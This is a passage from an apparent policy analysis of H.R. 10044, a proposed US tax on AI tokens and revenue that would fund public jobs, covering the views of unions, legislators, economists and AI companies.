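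The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, have concentrated on preventing job losses. Their president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to keep autonomous trucks and robotaxis off the road unless they have a human safety operator, according to Bomey. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would let a company replace its drivers and would offer them other work afterward.

In September O'Brien praised a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, which would tax technology companies to pay for training, paid work and a stronger safety net, so he isn't against AI taxes in general. Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes statements by O'Brien, Weingarten and Sperling. O'Brien liked that the bill puts "working people at the table" when companies introduce AI. Weingarten made the same point, and Sperling called the bill's revenue proposals "admirably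 detailed."

Weingarten and Sperling supported Casar's bill without choosing it over the alternatives. They may care more about getting some tax on AI companies, with the money going to workers, than about which version passes. If so, their endorsements would help Casar little in a contest between the two bills.

### What labor groups asked for elsewhere

Most of what unions asked Congress and the states to do about AI in 2026 did not involve taxes. In the spring, 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO, AFT, AFSCME, SEIU and CWA, sent Congress a letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). They asked for federal worker protections that would serve as "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could pass stricter laws. They also praised existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market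 data.

The Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union House members, had made similar requests in a March 5 letter. Its four co-chairs wanted stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a clear stand against federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state AI laws. They argued that workers need a union in order to have a say in how employers use AI.

Neither letter mentions an AI tax, but both came before Casar published his plan on May 28, so the omission is not evidence of what the signers think of his bill. The AFL-CIO's convention in June is slightly better evidence, because the plan was public by then. The convention document, AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), includes a long section on AI that does not call for an AI tax. However, it says that government, employers and "Big Tech" must share responsibility for a stronger safety net, and that workers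 should share in the economic gains from technology. A tax on AI companies would be one way to do both.

The federation's main demand is that employers be required to bargain over AI before they use it. After Casar introduced the bill, the federation's technology research arm returned to the subject in a series of papers with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. The first, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, is about unemployment insurance and the safety net. The second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on November 30 and recommends the PRO Act, a long-standing bill to make it easier to form unions.

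A union has good reason to prefer bargaining. A contract can protect workers while they still have their jobs, by stopping an employer from replacing them or using software to track them. It also gives workers a reason to join the union. A federal tax does neither, although it could help the large majority of American workers who have no union contract.

Surveillance is another common concern. *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), by DC 37, AFSCME's largest affiliate in New York City, supports a state bill that would restrict electronic monitoring and require employers to notify workers of it in writing. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 94 percent said employers should tell them if AI is monitoring them, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Labor advocates also want advance notice when an employer plans to cut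 jobs because of AI.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would do little to meet the demands unions made in 2026. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill doesn't mention a duty to bargain over AI, limits on monitoring or advance notice of layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would study AI's effects on work, but a national study wouldn't warn individual workers that they were about to lose their jobs. The summary also doesn't mention preempting state laws, so the bill seems compatible with the unions' wish to keep them. A union could support the bill and still need several other laws to get what it asked for.

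### Democrats in Congress

Ro Khanna, who became a cosponsor on August 20, represents part of Silicon Valley and has his own jobs plan. As of August 24, Khanna, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs were the only cosponsors. Later coverage does not appear to name any others.

A low cosponsor count in August is weak evidence of opposition, because the House is usually in recess then and members have fewer chances to recruit each other. But the Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, and most had not yet cosponsored their chair's bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who proposed the data center moratorium with Sanders, had not signed on, and neither had Casar's predecessor, Pramila Jayapal. The Labor Caucus's co-chairs, Debbie Dingell, Steven Horsford, Donald Norcross and Mark Pocan, were also missing. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not joined either, but party leaders cosponsor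 few bills. The bill had no Republican cosponsors, and the sponsors' release named no senator who would introduce a matching bill.

Casar told Semafor that the basic idea of the Progressive Caucus's wider AI plan is that "you shouldn't lose your freedoms because of the development of AI." He wants stronger data privacy, limits on AI surveillance, and a ban on the government buying personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect. He hopes Republicans who care about civil liberties will support these measures. The tax and jobs program has no such obvious allies on the right, so it depends more on agreement among Democrats.

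They had not done so by the fall. In late September, Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) described the party as still working out a clear position. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which Semafor expected to publish its own proposals. This gives the sponsors a way to put the tax before the whole party. But none of the other four co-chairs had cosponsored the bill by August 24, and one, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, has proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers in AI.

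## What economists and tax experts say

Most of the experts who criticized AI taxes in 2026 were not writing about H.R. 10044. Some wrote before Casar introduced it, and others were responding to senators' plans for taxing data centers. In August, Leddy discussed several of their views alongside the bill. Later that month, Sarah Kessler of DealBook raised some of the same objections with Casar in the interview that MATR reprinted.

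### Slowing AI down and raising money

The day after Casar introduced the bill, Gordon and Patel published *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* for the Tax Policy Center in Washington. They argued that the two usual aims of an AI tax, reducing AI use and raising money, conflict. The more the tax reduces use by making AI more expensive, the less AI is left to tax. Senator Ron Wyden's data center plan prompted the article, which did not mention Casar's bill.

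If businesses had a fixed AI budget of $100 billion and sellers passed on the whole tax, the bill's starting rate of 3 percent of revenue would raise $2.9 billion and reduce AI use by about 3 percent. A 30 percent rate would reduce AI use by 23 percent and raise $23 billion, rather than the $30 billion it would raise if use didn't fall. The tax therefore loses some revenue by reducing AI use, but very little at low rates.

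Low rates also do little to slow AI. If the price of AI halves every year, a 3 percent tax makes customers wait about two weeks longer for the same price, and a 30 percent tax makes them wait four or five months longer.

Casar wants the tax to slow the use of AI. When Kessler asked why he considers this an advantage, he compared the tax to the child labor laws of the Industrial Revolution and the nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age. On this view, the tax succeeds because it either prevents layoffs or pays for new jobs. But his argument holds only if rates are far above the starting ones. It also treats all AI use alike, including use that eliminates no jobs.

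Gordon and Patel also argue that lawmakers are worrying about the wrong danger. They consider the national debt a more certain problem than mass job loss, and an AI tax too small to change it. They rely on a study by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, which estimates how four scenarios would affect the federal budget. The study starts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. It then adds faster productivity growth from AI and varies who loses work and who gets the extra income.

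| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Inequality grows | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth | 126% of GDP |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | the top fifth | 126% of GDP |
| 4. Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% of GDP |

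AI lowers the debt by 39 points of GDP in the first scenario and 49 in the others, but debt still ends well above today's level. Gordon and Patel wrote that AI lowers debt most when it eliminates jobs and the gains go to people at the top. That is slightly misleading, because AI lowers debt just as much in the second scenario, where nobody loses a job.

The fourth scenario matters most for tax policy. The economy grows much faster than in the second scenario, but the debt is the same because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15 percent of the new capital income. If it collected 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for households in the top fifth, debt would be 94 percentage points lower, at about 81 percent of GDP. This result is Gordon and Patel's best evidence for taxing capital instead of AI.

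The debt figures are uncertain. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue. The authors warn that the improvement may be partly an illusion, since Congress has usually let much of that spending grow as fast as the economy. Modeling by the Budget Lab at Yale was somewhat more favorable. In its most optimistic case, with strong growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

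Casar could fairly answer that his bill is not meant to reduce the debt, since all the money would go into the jobs fund. A more awkward problem for him is that the bill's unemployment trigger would miss much of the damage in these scenarios. In the third scenario, AI puts about 3 million people out of work, but unemployment rises by only one percentage point because many of them leave the labor force. In the fourth, unemployment rises by two points and labor force participation falls by four. U-4 leaves out people who retire early or go on disability benefits, so the tax rate could stay fairly low while millions of people had no work.

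### Taxing a business input

Economists regard the tokens a company buys as an input, like steel or electricity. Kessler told Casar that many economists consider taxing an input less efficient than raising the tax on corporate profits.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm can do a client's accounts with $70 of staff time and $30 of tokens, or by hand with $100.50 of staff time. It uses AI because that saves 50 cents. A 3 percent tax, passed on to the firm in full, raises the token bill to $30.90 and the total to $100.90, so the firm goes back to working by hand. The government collects nothing, and the work costs 50 cents more than it did before the tax. If working by hand cost $110, the firm would keep using AI and try to add the 90 cents of tax to the client's bill. If the client is a restaurant, some of that ends up in its menu prices.

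A tax on profit doesn't change which method is more profitable for the firm. If the client pays $120, the firm makes $20 with AI and $19.50 without it. After a 21 percent tax, it keeps $15.80 with AI and about $15.40 without it. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave a general version of this argument, showing that under certain conditions a government should tax final consumption and leave the inputs of production untaxed.

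*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applied that principle to AI seven months before the bill appeared. Anton Korinek, who has an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, and Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia think taxes will have to shift from labor to consumption as AI reduces the demand for workers. They accept a token tax on personal chatbot use but would exempt sales to businesses, so that the tax isn't charged again at each stage of production. For now, they oppose taxes on computing power and robots. They would tax AI systems' accumulated resources only if the systems came to run companies on their own and reinvested almost everything.

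H.R. 10044 does nearly the opposite. Casar originally wanted a higher rate on corporate use than on personal use, and the bill taxes both. If Congress adopted Korinek and Lockwood's exemption, the tax would miss nearly every sale that could lead to someone losing a job, because employers are the ones who replace workers. The exemption would therefore defeat the purpose of a tax meant to make automation more expensive, though it makes sense for a government that needs revenue.

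The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, raised a different problem with token taxes. When tokens are expensive, companies stop experimenting and stick to uses with a sure return, such as cheaper customer support. If so, the tax might discourage new products more than layoffs. The effect would be slight at 2 or 3 percent but would grow with the rate.

The efficiency argument also depends on what happens to the workers. In the bookkeeping example, working by hand costs 50 cents more and pays for $30.50 more staff time. The extra 50 cents is wasted if the bookkeepers would otherwise find similar jobs within a few weeks, but it is a cheap way to keep them employed if they would otherwise be out of work for a year. The case against an input tax therefore weakens as unemployment rises, which gives some support to a rate that starts low and rises. This does not help Casar defend a rate that would also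 go up in an ordinary recession, when businesses would already be struggling.

Casar answered Kessler on different grounds. He said an AI tax is better because "we tax something that would grow as unemployment grows," while profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself." In his May article, he also argued that an AI tax works "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit."

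The point about timing is a good one for AI companies. Gordon and Patel concede that real revenue from a tax on AI windfalls may be years away. But the companies that buy AI and fire people are often profitable already, and a higher corporate tax would reach them in the same year. Profits are also more closely related to the problem than he suggests. In the fourth scenario above, which has the worst job losses, all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

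Raising the corporate tax rate would also bring in more than the AI tax. The Congressional Budget Office expects the corporate income tax to raise $404 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. With the rate at 21 percent, one extra percentage point would raise about $19 billion a year if companies didn't change their behavior. The AI tax would raise $3 billion on $100 billion of sales.

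Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government in May that the corporate income tax has already failed for large multinationals, so "we still need something new." In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) agree that the tax has failed but would repair it. Writing for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) four days after the bill came out, they discussed minimum taxes on profits that companies move to tax havens, and heavier taxes on capital gains. Under current law, an investor who never sells her shares in an AI company never pays income tax on their increase in value, and her heirs never pay it on the increase up to her death. Ending the heirs' exemption is one of several options Gordon and Patel list for taxing capital income more heavily. The brief describes these options, along with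 AI taxes and public ownership, without recommending one approach.

A tax on sales doesn't account for a company's costs. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low tax rates and broad tax bases, criticizes Wyden's plan for this reason. A 4 percent tax on gross receipts takes 40 percent of profit from a company with a 10 percent margin, and 200 percent from one with a 2 percent margin. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches the same conclusion. At the 3 percent rate in H.R. 10044, a company with a 2 percent margin would owe 150 percent of its profit unless it could raise its prices. Large developers with few rivals could probably do so, but a small reseller of someone else's model might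 not survive unless the bill's size cutoff, which is unknown, exempts it.

Not all of the bill's supporters think a token tax is the only way to tax AI. Ramzanali endorsed H.R. 10044 in August, but in his October survey of 34 AI taxes he recommends none over the others. The survey lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general reforms, such as a higher corporate tax. Two of the automation taxes, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers, would fall on employers who cut jobs, so they would fit the sponsors' complaint about layoffs better than a tax on every AI sale. But they would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide why each worker left.

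### Defining a token

Tokens make a poor unit of measurement. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They add that each company can change its method whenever it likes, so Congress would be "taxing a measurement that private companies themselves control."

This objection would make a tax on the number of tokens unworkable. Tom Steyer had such a tax in mind when, as a candidate for governor of California, he proposed "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. The objection applies much less to H.R. 10044. The bill taxes the tokens' market value, so a company gains nothing by changing their size, and the revenue measure does not require a definition of a token. It is still difficult to decide which revenue comes from AI when a company sells it as part of something else, but this is a familiar kind of accounting dispute.

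Falling prices also affect the two designs differently. A fixed tax of 10 cents per million tokens would be 2 percent of the price if a million tokens cost $5. If competition cut the price to 50 cents, the same tax would be 20 percent of the price, without a vote in Congress. Under the bill, it would stay at 2 percent. This protects customers from a sudden jump in the tax rate, but it ties the jobs fund to how much people spend on AI. Only a tax on the number of tokens would reliably raise more money as use grows, as Casar hopes.

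### Moving to foreign or self-hosted models

Critics of AI taxes often warn that they will push AI business abroad. The Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome wrote in August that if Americans block data centers, the work "picks up overseas instead," as Leddy reported. Lautz and colleagues made a similar point about the plans of Wyden and Senator Mark Warner, which cover only data centers in the United States. The AI Daily Brief quoted the technology executive Palmer Luckey, who said a token tax would tax American companies and make foreign models more attractive.

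H.R. 10044 taxes the companies behind the models, not the buildings that Lincicome and the Tax Foundation were writing about, so an American company that moved its servers to Canada would presumably still owe the tax. Luckey's objection applies better to this bill. A Chinese or French developer that sells access to American customers might owe the tax as a seller, but the Treasury would have trouble collecting from a company with no American office. PolicyRisk's summary does not cover how the bill treats such sellers.

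Exports may matter more. European value-added taxes exempt goods that leave the country, so exporters can compete abroad on equal terms. PolicyRisk mentions no such exemption in the bill. If there isn't one, OpenAI would owe tax on a sale to a German bank, while a French competitor would not. A simple exemption would fix this. Casar's answer on competition with China was that he has no interest in a race that leaves both countries' workers as victims, which does not address the export problem.

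An easier way to avoid the tax is to run an open-weight model, foreign or American, instead of buying tokens. The workforce-cost rule that Rep. Greg Casar's office describes closes this gap in the case that worries Casar most, when a company replaces workers with AI. A bank that fired its call center staff would still owe the tax if it ran a Chinese model instead of buying tokens from Anthropic.

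The rule has a loophole, though, which Wamhoff and colleagues identified while discussing automation taxes in general. If the tax applies when a company replaces its employees, a new competitor can avoid it by using machines from the start. A startup that opens an all-AI call center has no workforce costs to reduce, so it would pay no tax on an open-weight model. The older company it drives out of business might have paid the tax for cutting half its staff.

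At the starting rates, few companies would run their own model to avoid the tax. A company that spends $10 million a year on tokens would save $200,000 to $300,000 in tax, enough to pay one or two engineers to run the model. At an assumed rate of 12 percent, it would save $1.2 million and have a much stronger incentive to switch. The tax would therefore lose the most revenue to avoidance when unemployment is high and the jobs fund most needs the money.

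### Does the tax code favor automation?

The sponsors say the tax would help cancel out a tax break for replacing workers. The Tax Foundation denies that the break exists.

The sponsors' argument goes back to a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was above 25 percent, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. They concluded that the country had automated too much, because companies were sometimes buying machines that were barely better than the workers they replaced. The estimates are old, but the gap remains. Dynan and colleagues cite a current CBO figure of around 6 percent for the tax rate on new equipment.

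One reason it is so low is a rule called expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase. The usual alternative is depreciation, which spreads the deduction over several years. Congress allowed full expensing in 2017, let it start to phase out, and then made it permanent in the 2025 tax law.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu argues that the new law removed part of a tax penalty on machines rather than favoring them over workers. Companies have always been able to deduct wages at once, but they used to wait years for their deductions on equipment, and inflation and interest made the late deductions worth less. They still wait for deductions on most long-lived assets.

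Wamhoff and colleagues see the same law as a subsidy. They compare a $500,000 machine that a company pays off over ten years with an employee who earns the same amount over that time. The company can deduct the machine's full price in the first year, which cuts its tax by $105,000 at the 21 percent rate, but it has to deduct the wages year by year.

Muresianu is right about expensing on its own, but ITEP is right when the company borrows, as in that example. A company that paid cash for the machine would deduct the $500,000 in the year it spent it, just as it deducts wages when it pays them. A company that borrows gets the deduction years before it has paid most of the price, and it can usually deduct the interest as well. Wamhoff and colleagues note that even many supporters of expensing think the two deductions together go too far.

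But Muresianu's denial covers only taxes on business income, not payroll tax, which Casar was complaining about. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank, counts payroll tax and concludes that the tax code makes automating a task relatively cheaper than hiring someone, according to Leddy in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*.

Accounting for payroll tax can reverse the conclusion about the bookkeeping firm. Suppose its staff costs include the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax. Without that tax, doing the accounts would cost $93.36 by hand and $95.03 with AI. The firm was using AI only because of the payroll tax, and the token tax moved it back to the method that would be cheaper without the payroll tax. The example exaggerates the effect a little, because many economists think workers bear most of the payroll tax through lower wages, but it shows that an input tax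 can correct a distortion as well as cause one.

H.R. 10044 is an indirect remedy for the bias ITEP describes. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill includes no change to expensing or to the deduction for interest. A business that buys tokens deducts them as it deducts wages, so expensing gives it no special reason to prefer AI. The benefit of expensing goes to the companies that buy chips and build data centers, and reaches their customers only through lower prices. Repealing expensing would be more direct, but it would also affect other equipment, such as tractors and delivery trucks.

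Congress could also cut the tax on labor. Dynan and colleagues estimate that ending payroll taxes would make workers about 15 percent cheaper to employ. The government would lose about $1.8 trillion a year in revenue, more than any plausible AI tax could raise.

### Is AI costing jobs yet?

In July 2026, Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, reviewed the research for a Senate subcommittee. In her written testimony (Palagashvili 2026, in *AI and the American Workforce*), she found no sign so far of broad job losses from AI, but some possible harm to young people.

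Some of the studies behind the first finding compare national employment and unemployment before and after generative AI arrived, and find little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to Danish administrative records and found little effect on earnings or hours at the workplaces that adopted it. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues used a nationally representative survey of American businesses and found that more than 95 percent of the firms that used AI reported no change in their total number of employees. Of all the firms that used AI, 44 percent used it to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones.

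The 95 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems because it is a share of firms, and most firms are small. If the other 5 percent include several very large employers, many people could lose their jobs while nearly all firms report no change. The survey also doesn't show whether a firm would have hired more people without AI.

The evidence on workers aged 22 to 25 is more worrying. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. They compared young workers in jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service, with older workers and with people in less exposed jobs. The first version of their paper, in August 2025, found a 13 percent relative fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found tentative evidence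 that fewer people of that age were starting jobs in exposed occupations. Neither study found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

Palagashvili gives three reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Young people in occupations with little exposure to AI have also been doing worse. And payroll records miss people who work for themselves. In her own research, new business applications of the kind that rarely lead to hiring rose 26.8 percent in AI-exposed sectors between early 2024 and early 2026, but fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Solo self-employment rose 20 percent in the ten most exposed occupations and hardly changed in the ten least exposed.

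The first reason is a strong argument against any claim that AI started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse. The last could support either side, because some of the new freelancers may have used AI to set up on their own, while others may be graduates who couldn't find a job. Palagashvili acknowledges that her figures don't show what caused the change.

All of this research covers AI tools that companies had adopted by the first half of 2026, so it provides little evidence about later ones. Federal surveys also limit the research. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any part of their business, rather than only in producing goods or services, and the share reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent. Palagashvili wants surveys to ask workers which of their tasks AI has changed. The bill's funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics would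 help with that, and it is probably the part of H.R. 10044 that critics would accept most easily.

Muresianu sees no evidence yet of massive disruption and rejects tax policy designed for a scenario that still belongs to "science fiction." The same article proposes changes that would make sense whatever AI does, such as larger deductions for worker training, a reform of unemployment insurance and a shift toward taxing consumption. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for clearer evidence before making bigger changes has a downside. Between 2000 and 2007, the United States lost 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs as Chinese imports grew, and most of the debate about this "China shock" took place after the harm had become entrenched. They suggest that Congress could start some programs on a small scale now, or pass laws that take effect automatically when unemployment stays above a set level.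 Their examples are aid for laid-off workers and public purchases of company shares, and they don't endorse a token tax. But a small program that grows with unemployment is also the basic idea of H.R. 10044, so their proposal is the closest to expert support for the bill outside the sponsors' own list.

### Jobs, cash or training

Casar rejects a small basic income because Americans want to work, and he rejects relying on training alone because it doesn't create jobs. There is decent evidence that Americans want to work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent a universal cash payment.

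In an experiment, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and others only cash. The work improved their mental well-being more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees in a camp have little else to do, so the result may not carry over to the United States. German research also suggests that part of the harm of unemployment is social. Long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement and nobody expected them to work anymore.

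However, a public job costs far more than a cash payment. The $3 billion that would pay for 30,000 public jobs could instead give $15,000 each to 200,000 unemployed people. Divided among all Americans as a universal basic income, it would come to about $9 each. A basic income of $15,000 for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. The realistic alternative to Casar's program is therefore cash for people who have lost their jobs. The United States already provides this through unemployment insurance, which usually replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks.

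Several critics of AI taxes would rather improve existing support for laid-off workers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, recommends better unemployment insurance and training in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Bunn and Muresianu (whose name Fortune misspelled as "Muresiano") warn against a special program for workers who lose jobs to AI. They point to Trade Adjustment Assistance, which few eligible workers used, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Laid-off workers can get unemployment insurance without showing whether trade or AI caused the layoff.

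The bill's job grants apparently would not either, so the warning does not apply to them. It applies better to the open-weight rule, under which the government would have to show why a company's workforce costs fell.

Public jobs programs can grow very large, as the Works Progress Administration did, but they have rarely led to regular employment. In 2018 the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled the results of more than 200 evaluations of programs for the unemployed around the world. Training tended to improve people's job prospects after two or three years. Public jobs had little effect on people's chances of later finding ordinary work, and sometimes reduced them. This is a serious weakness in a normal economy, where the aim is to get people back into private jobs. If AI permanently reduced the number of those jobs, the programs would be better judged by the value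 of the work itself and of having something to do.

Dynan and colleagues suggest three tests for that situation. The jobs should need little training or equipment, give people a sense of purpose, and not displace private jobs that produce the same thing. Construction fails the first test because it depends on skilled workers and machinery much more than it did in the 1930s. Caring for children and the elderly could pass all three, since many families will need care that they can't afford. H.R. 10044 would pay for both kinds of work. By these tests, the Work Protection Administration should favor care jobs over the housing projects that the sponsors mention first.

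Some forms of retraining have a better record than Casar's line about swimming lessons on the Titanic suggests. Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that the federal government has a long history of large retraining programs, "none of it very good." Lawrence Katz and colleagues reached a similar verdict on government programs in general, but they found large and lasting gains in earnings from programs that screen applicants, train them for an industry that is hiring locally and support them along the way. Benjamin Hyman found that the training and other help in Trade Adjustment Assistance also raised earnings, although the benefit faded by the end of a decade.

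Those successes depended on employers who were hiring. Casar's point holds if AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear, but is much weaker if most losses are in a few occupations while others are short of workers. The bill's training money would go through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. According to Leddy, the American Action Forum found that two of that law's main programs are good at getting people into jobs quickly but don't teach them the skills employers will need later. Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, partly blames low spending. The United States spends about a fifth as much on such programs, relative to the size of its economy, as the average advanced country.

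Wage insurance, which PolicyRisk's summary of the bill does not mention, pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a new job at lower pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 and over could get half the difference for up to two years, until the program lapsed in 2022. Hyman and two coauthors found that eligible workers had substantially higher employment and earnings in the short run. At half the difference, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $10,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of a public job. Wage insurance works only while private employers are hiring, so it could not replace public jobs in a depression. In the milder scenarios, where most people find new work at lower pay, it would help many more people than public jobs would for the same money.

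## How AI companies, business groups and Republicans responded

No major AI company appears to have taken a public position on H.R. 10044. For the September 1 Fortune article, Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the AI taxes and public-ownership plans that members of Congress had proposed, and neither answered. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs did not answer Fortune's requests for comment either, so the companies' lack of reply is weak evidence of their views.

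Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also seem to have made no statement about the bill, and neither do the trade groups most likely to speak for them: the US Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Their silence doesn't show whether they oppose it. A company has little reason to attack a bill with three cosponsors, all from the minority party, and a public statement would mostly draw attention to it.

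### Lobbying records

Federal law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which issues they lobbied on, usually with bill numbers. They don't have to report which side they took. The first reports that could list H.R. 10044 cover July through September 2026, and no known report lists it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in those three months, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

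The increase can't be attributed to one tax bill. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the 119th Congress, and AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust law that quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic had concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the spring, before Casar introduced the bill. Quartz (2026) listed copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement among the other subjects that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

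The companies would have much more reason to lobby on the bill if it began to advance in Congress. At the starting rate, a developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million a year. That is about ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together would spend on lobbying in a year at their recent pace.

### Taxes that industry figures have proposed

Several people in the technology industry have themselves suggested taxes on AI. The table compares their ideas with the bill. The fourth column assumes a developer earns $10 billion a year, all from selling tokens, and loses no sales because of the tax.

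| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate | Yearly cost to the developer | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | token value or AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% or 3% at first, rising with unemployment | $300 million at first | public jobs and some training |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | revenue from the use of models | 3% | $300 million | redistribution, without details |
| Gabriel Weinberg, April 2026 | what customers pay for tokens | 10% | $1 billion | a reserve for displaced workers |
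| Bill Gates, August 2026 | tokens and robots | none reported | unknown | replacing lost income tax |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | mainly capital gains and corporate profits | none reported | depends on profit | not tied to one program |

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government could collect 3 percent of the revenue from model use and have it "redistributed in some way." The bill's starting rate on revenue is also 3 percent. Amodei said the levy was against his own economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem," Osmonbekov reported.

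The two plans would still produce different tax bills for some companies. Company B in the earlier example, whose tokens were worth far more than its revenue, would owe $120 million under Amodei's levy and $180 million under H.R. 10044. The gap would widen as unemployment rose, because H.R. 10044's rate would rise with it, while Amodei suggested a flat rate.

He returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, which Roll Call quoted. He argued that the "extreme levels of inequality" he expects would justify "a more robust tax policy," and warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of it, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." He does not seem to have said publicly whether he considers H.R. 10044 a good version or a bad one.

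Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, would go much further than the sponsors. In April he proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, roughly in line with employers' payroll taxes, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). He said his company was willing to pay it.

Even at that rate, the surcharge would usually be less than the payroll tax an employer saves, because AI normally costs less than the worker it replaces. In the earlier example of a $60,000 employee and $20,000 worth of AI, the surcharge would be $2,000, less than half the payroll tax saving. The rate would have to be about 23 percent to cancel that saving.

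Weinberg wants the government to start collecting the money now, keep it in a "lockbox" for displaced workers, and decide later exactly how to use it. If AI companies sold $100 billion of tokens a year, his surcharge would raise $50 billion in five years, enough to pay for 500,000 one-year public jobs at $100,000 each. The bill's sponsors would start hiring earlier, which would leave less money for a crisis.

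Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, proposed a tax on robots in 2017. In August 2026 he called for taxing both tokens and robots, arguing that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Casar makes a similar complaint about payroll tax, but H.R. 10044 would tax robots only indirectly, through the AI models that some of them run on. Gates also wants to replace the income tax revenue that the government would lose if fewer people worked. The bill would do little about that, because it would spend its revenue on new jobs and training instead of the programs that income tax now pays for.

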